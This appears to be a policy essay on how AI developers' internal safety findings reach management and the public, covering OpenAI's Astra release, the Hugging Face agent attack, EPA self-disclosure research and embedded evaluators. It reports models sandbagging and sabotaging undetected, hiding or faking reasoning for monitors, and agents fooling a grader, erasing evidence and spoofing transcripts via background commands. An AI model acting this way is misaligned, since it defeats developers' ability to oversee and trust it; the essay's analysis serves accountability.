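Further tests confirmed the rating. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed the release and added safeguards, including monitoring that it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

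The safety staff deserve the credit for finding out what Astra could do, since no outside event revealed it. However, the rating came less than three weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, when ignoring another warning about hacking would have been very hard to defend. The finding was also less awkward than most, because it implied that the model was very capable, which may attract customers who write software, whereas a finding that a model flatters people in distress would not help to sell it.

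On the day of the release, OpenAI published a more awkward finding in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra is harder to monitor than the company's previous leading model and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI justified the release by saying that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may be a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI paused work after the hacking result, as its framework required, while its main response to the decline in monitorability was to promise more investigation.

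### What Anthropic held back

There is less evidence that Anthropic gave anything up because of a finding. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The model's abilities were presumably the reason, but Anthropic has not said publicly which test results led to the restrictions, who argued for them or how much revenue they cost.

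In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release. This doesn't clearly count as another sacrifice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so the company was still getting much of the model's benefit, and any danger from internal use remained.

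Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, which made it easier to continue. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards. In August it published a report on its models' risks and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said no pause was necessary if it followed the safeguards in the report. The argument about competitors may be correct, but almost any developer could use it at almost any time, so it gives an internal safety unit very little to hold management to.

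### Advice, veto and stop authority

A finding's influence depends partly on the power of the person who reports it. Someone with only the right to advise can recommend a delay, which management can ignore. Someone with a veto can refuse an approval the company needs to proceed. Someone with stop authority has a recognised right to halt an activity on safety grounds, including one already under way.

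| Power | If the holder stays silent | If management disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The activity goes ahead | Management goes ahead anyway | Testers say that GPT-4o feels off |
| Veto | The activity waits | Management has to persuade the holder, replace them or change the rule | An officer has to approve a release |
| Stop authority | The activity continues | Management has to arrange a restart | A responder ends a test run at night |

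A nervous officer with a veto can delay a release by doing nothing, but a responder who is too nervous to use stop authority lets a test continue. A veto is therefore the stronger protection when there is a clear moment of decision, such as a launch. It doesn't help during a test that has already been approved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running, so only someone prepared to stop them could have helped.

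OpenAI now uses both powers for Astra. A version of the model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, and the monitoring system pages people who can stop its work. Who controls the restart matters almost as much, because if a manager can resume a test an hour later, the responder's decision is in effect only advice.

A rule written in advance can strengthen all three powers. The testers who doubted GPT-4o had to argue both that something was wrong and that it justified a delay. The staff who tested Astra only had to show that it might be at the Critical level, because OpenAI had already decided that such a model needed stronger safeguards during development. But management can rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

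### Whether workers use a right to stop work

Many industrial companies tell every worker that they may stop a dangerous job. Two well-known American cases illustrate why workers may not do so.

In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the factory floor. Another worker had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. Six years later, in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the men had been entitled to refuse. It upheld a federal rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no safer alternative. The rule forbids employers to punish such workers, but it doesn't oblige employers to pay them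 for the work they refuse.

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop work. On 20 April 2010, the crew saw several signs of trouble in the well and carried on, and the explosion that evening killed 11 people. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work had contributed to the blowout. The crew had good reason to stop because their own lives were at risk, but each sign had an explanation that seemed good enough at the time. Since 2013, US offshore regulations have sensibly required companies to give all staff the stop authority that the Deepwater Horizon crew already had.

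Neither case shows how often workers use the right, and successful stops rarely become famous. They do suggest two obstacles, the personal cost of stopping and doubt about whether the danger is real. Giving the right to more people doesn't necessarily overcome either of them. Suppose that ten people can stop a job and that each would do so with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stops it is

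1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If each person assumes that one of the other nine will act, and the individual probability falls to 2%, the chance drops to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

An AI developer's staff have further reasons to hesitate. The federal rule protects workers who fear for their own safety, but the laboratory procedure does not endanger the tester. An expensive training run may also be harder to interrupt than a repair job, and the harm is harder to picture than a fall. However, a developer can often save its progress and resume later, so a short pause costs much less than abandoning the run.

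Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, a responder who pauses a run is doing what the company asked, while a responder who lets it continue has to explain why. That should make stopping a run less risky for responders personally, provided managers don't complain about every pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it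 for the monitors.

Some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that many employees have these doubts. Anthropic is right about internal use, since a model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the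 break-in at Hugging Face.

If the report is right, staff at both companies have recognised a hazard and are discussing it with each other, so neither company can plausibly claim later that nobody saw the danger. It is not yet clear what management will decide. The doubts would also have spread quite widely inside the companies before the public heard of them, and the public would have heard from unnamed people talking to a journalist rather than from a safety report.

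Because the sources are anonymous, however, readers can't tell how many work on safety, how many have tested the models themselves or how many are repeating what colleagues told them. "Many employees" could mean most of the safety staff or a small share of everyone. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even if 25 sources all worked there, they would make up less than 0.5% of its staff. The sources may also have had motives that readers can't assess, such as winning an internal argument or making their employer's technology sound impressive.

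Named people and published tests make the report more credible. In September, three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity this decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). They included Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and publicly agreed with Coxon. Their warnings concerned the technology's future more than a particular unreleased model. OpenAI's own tests of Astra support the narrower claim that newer models reveal less in their chain of thought, though OpenAI did release Astra.

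The companies' own procedures will produce better evidence. The Anthropic employees who receive unredacted Risk Reports can check whether the next one reflects their colleagues' doubts. At OpenAI, if many staff think a new model is unsafe, the company's written case for accepting the model's risks should include their reasons.

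## What reaches the outside world, and how outside checks change it

Nobody has measured how many of the hazards that AI developers find stay inside the company. The closest measurement comes from American pollution control in the 1990s, when the government offered lower fines to companies that voluntarily reported problems they had found themselves (self-disclosure). Companies did report problems, but mostly faulty paperwork.

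### What polluters disclosed

Pfaff and Sanchirico studied 137 cases that companies brought to the EPA under its self-audit policy between 1994 and 1999. They compared the roughly 3,400 violations in these cases with those the agency found by its usual methods in the same years. A company commits a reporting violation if, for example, it doesn't tell the authorities which chemicals it stores, and an emissions violation if it lets the chemicals run into a river.

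| | Companies disclosed | The EPA found |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping faults | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The fines give a rough idea of how serious the EPA thought each violation was. A few huge penalties raise the court average, but even the administrative fines were about three times as large as those for disclosed violations. The gap also appears within most individual laws. Under the main hazardous waste law, the average fine was $468 for a disclosed violation and $20,537 for one the agency pursued administratively.

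In one of the largest disclosures, the telephone company GTE admitted 511 failures, across 229 sites, to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Firefighters have good reason to want to know where the acid is, but a missing notice is much less serious than a leak.

Some of the gap would exist even if every company had been perfectly candid, because the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. The data also cover only what companies disclosed, not everything they found, so a company that discovered a leak, repaired it and told nobody would have helped the river without appearing in the figures. Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the violations, but reporting faults still dominate when only one violation is counted per case.

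Pfaff and Sanchirico can't say for certain why companies disclosed such minor things, but one of their explanations comes down to a simple rule. The discount doesn't cover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. Let *F* be the whole fine, *x* the share of it that the discount removes, and *p* the chance that the EPA would have found the violation anyway. The company pays *F*(1 − *x*) if it discloses and *pF* on average if it keeps quiet, so disclosure is cheaper when

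*x* > 1 − *p*.

Whether disclosure makes financial sense depends on the percentage discount and the chance of getting caught, not the size of the fine. GTE had saved very little by not filing its notices, so the discount removed 98% of its fine, and disclosure made sense if the chance of getting caught was above 2%. A factory that had saved money for years by not buying a filter might get only 40% off, so disclosure would make sense only if the chance of getting caught was above 60%.

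Companies may have had other reasons to disclose reporting faults rather than pollution. Private citizens can sometimes sue a company that admits to pollution, but generally not one that has corrected a reporting fault. Pfaff and Sanchirico speculate that some companies may also have hoped that disclosing many small violations would keep inspectors away from larger ones.

Disclosing a hazard may hurt an AI developer mainly by delaying a release, and no discount on a fine would make up for that. If developers reason like the companies in the EPA's files, they will mostly disclose hazards that are easy to fix or that outsiders are about to find anyway. A long list of published findings is then weak evidence of candour, unless disclosing some of them set the developer back.

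### Which companies carry out their promises

A company that discloses small problems might still be getting safer. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this on industrial facilities that had joined the same EPA programme and were subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But only facilities that already had clean records showed strong evidence of improvement. Those with poor records didn't get noticeably better, and regulators didn't relax their scrutiny of them.

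In Toffel and Short's explanation, inspectors can't see most internal monitoring, so a company can set up procedures and then not follow them, or follow them incompetently. Joining a typical voluntary programme is almost no burden, so careless companies can join as easily as careful ones. Admitting a violation is a greater burden, so it gives the regulator more information. Even so, a facility that has always struggled to comply may lack the skill or the will to act on what its audits find, and promising more audits doesn't change that.

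*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same two researchers, looked more closely at follow-through, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A facility that signs up under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, whereas steady inspection of the whole industry reminds everyone that the subject matters and stops careful companies from losing out to careless ones. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to follow through.

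These studies compare facilities that chose to join with others that didn't, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the results. They still make it hard to believe that self-regulation can replace inspection. AI developers have no equivalent of the EPA's routine factory inspections, and no regulator has a decade of compliance records to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

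### Changing who pays the auditor

An outside auditor who needs the company's goodwill doesn't help much. This claim rested mostly on reasoning about incentives until an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* how they worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old system and randomly picked 233 for a new one, which differed in several ways:

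- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

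The plants responded by polluting less, even though the pollution limits and penalties had not changed. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd if readings follow a bell curve. That is a modest improvement, but the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment introduced its changes as a package, so it can't show, for example, how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. But two competent people assessing whether an AI model would sabotage its developer could honestly disagree, and a repeat check might not settle who was right.

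### What outsiders added after the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it promised a review with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published the results on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day, so readers can compare what OpenAI disclosed with what outsiders found.

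| | OpenAI's account | The outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | Officially 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Why agents attacked | Looking up answers online was a primary driver, and worries about the grader kept agents going | Agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the grader |
| Scale | A "swarm" of agents | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack |
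| Tampering with records | None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read | About 7% of transcripts contained faked results, all in small tests |
| How staff responded | Missed warnings and a decision to let tests continue | Outside the agreed scope |

The two accounts of the motive differ more in emphasis than in fact, but the difference affects the remedy. If agents were only hunting for an answer sheet, a developer could hide its answer sheets better. Agents that set out to deceive the grader were working against the developer's checks, which is more alarming. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that had seen an answer, considered themselves "poisoned" and looked for ways to erase the evidence from their records.

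The agents also faked results by appearing to run one command while a background process ran another, so that the transcript recorded the second command's output. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no case in which agents had done this on a large scale or altered old records, though they couldn't rule out either. A model can learn to falsify such transcripts, which matters to any safety team that relies on them.

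Outsiders supplied some of what OpenAI left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents, and that its technical report contained much less raw evidence than Hugging Face's. The investigators didn't publish the full prompt either, but they reported that it clearly told agents to use only one specified flaw. They add in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers described a general tendency among these models, since at least May, to create improvised message boards. In its account, OpenAI mentions one internal team that saw such activity at the time. It is unclear from the footnote when the other researchers learned about it.

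However, OpenAI disclosed more about its own staff than the investigators did. Everything the public knows about the June alert and the decision to carry on comes from OpenAI. The investigators had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it for its own researchers as well, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of looking for it themselves.

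On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they complained about the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. To see what might still be missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in their collection for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any outsider who has to rely on evidence selected by a company could use the same method.

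The review of the transcripts was a weaker part of the investigation. They were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

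OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. So the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but the investigators would have had to lie to hide a serious cut.

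METR needs good relations with AI developers, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They admit that this affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat depended more directly on the companies they audited.

OpenAI's other outside help will probably stay private. OpenAI says that it retained the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and that CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. American courts often let companies keep such work confidential, so the public may never learn whether CrowdStrike disagreed with anything. METR has since examined another part of OpenAI's safety work and, in October 2026, reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

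### Two versions of a risk report

An outside reader can also compare what a developer tells the public with what it tells its board. METR has done this with several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February Risk Report that covers the danger of a model automating AI research.

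For the second of these, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about particular passages and received answers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators also read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. Sharing the internal review was especially useful because it gave METR a chance to notice if the final report had ignored an objection from Anthropic's own staff.

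METR published its original review and an updated one, which covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside review can therefore affect what a company publishes as well as add a second opinion. The effect would be easier to judge if companies always marked which changes followed from an outsider's question.

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how a public version can be accurate and still leave out uncertainty. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested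 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But most readers would picture a comfortable margin, and there wasn't one. Outsiders know this only because a reader had seen both versions. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it, which is true and hard to avoid when the evidence is commercially sensitive. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only while METR remains independent.

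METR ran a similar exercise with several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR again stated that, apart from the cuts it had noted, it knew of no other important ones.

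All of these reviews depend on companies answering questions truthfully. That will be harder to rely on when an honest answer would prevent a major release.

### Assessors inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, moved from occasional reviews to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, followed on 16 November.

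| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Four organisations, including six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | What the agreed scope allows |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can cut confidential information |
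| Delay or veto | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Each organisation publishes its own results |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more weight to Anthropic's power to require cuts. Both are right, and how much reaches the public depends largely on how narrow the cuts are. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

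The two companies differ most in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas for its work at OpenAI, all concerned with whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Both are good subjects, but the tester's finding about the dangerous laboratory procedure would fall outside them. Someone with an employee's access to the company's internal tools might come across the tester's memo by accident, but somebody would still have to recognise what it meant.

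Sam Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but thinks it plausibly meets the terms of the White House Accord. He also welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

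OpenAI has conceded Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which may prove quite valuable. If OpenAI refused to provide important data, Apollo could describe that restriction, and readers would know how much weight to put on a reassuring result. OpenAI has also agreed to protocols for settling disputes and for discussions with employees, though employees may not talk freely so soon after the October dismissals.

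Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison helps convey the team's daily life but is misleading about its power. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas examiners have a government's authority and a bank can't ask them to leave.

The Gujarat experiment suggests what to look at here, because it changed the auditors' incentives and not just their access.

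| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Audits in the experiment | METR inside an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Nobody, but the developer supplies access and computing credits |
| Who checks the assessor's work | Hardly anyone | Engineers who repeat some measurements | Nobody on a regular basis |

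METR's payment arrangements are much closer to the experiment's than to the old system's. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, but it needs an invitation to see a developer's internal models or unredacted reports. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that specialises in assessing frontier models from the inside will always depend a little on the few companies that have them.

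A system in which all developers pay into a fund and a public body assigns the assessors would come closer to the experiment. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work, and each new team with access adds a security risk. Repeat checks look easier. A second organisation could redo a small, random part of each assessment, and the first would know in advance that this might happen. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

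### What the law obliges companies to report

Everything in the previous three sections happened because a company agreed to it. Legal duties to report are newer and narrower. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which lawmakers amended to follow it closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines and details for the companies that sign it.

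| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophe | Critical safety incidents, on California's model | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to people, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
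| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Risk assessments | Public summaries for new models, and regular confidential summaries on internal use | Public documents on the company's safety framework and new models | A detailed report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market |

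The Hugging Face attack shows how uncertain these categories are. It was a serious incident by ordinary standards, but nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, it would probably count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The agents certainly tried to deceive a grader, but lawyers could dispute whether a grader is a control and whether the attack showed a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. If OpenAI did file a report, the public wouldn't know, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

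The EU Code fits the case better. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. It is unclear whether EU rules cover a model that a company never releases, and OpenAI didn't intend to release the one that led the attack. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells that model to the public. The AI Office could therefore reasonably argue that it was entitled to a report, although OpenAI was running the model in an internal test without its usual safeguards.

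OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack faster than any of these deadlines would have required. Hugging Face was already investigating and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so discovery was close to certain. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, even the most self-interested company would disclose at that point. OpenAI might still have been just as prompt if nobody else had noticed.

Under all three sets of rules, a company also has days or weeks to report, starting only when it discovers an incident or its own part in one. The rules do little about the eight weeks in which different people at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. A short deadline could even make a manager slower to declare a strange event an incident, since the declaration starts the countdown.

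The duty to report risk assessments is more useful than the duty to report incidents for hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone. The tester's finding about the laboratory procedure is not an incident under any of these rules. But if the procedure could cause a catastrophe, the finding is relevant to the assessment that SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise when it releases the model. The EU also requires the company to explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office receives any available reports from outside evaluators too, so its staff can look for disagreements.

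A company has a lot of discretion over what its summary includes. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, though they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies, but California's attorney general would have to learn that the tester's finding existed before enforcing the ban over it, most likely from an embedded assessor or the tester.
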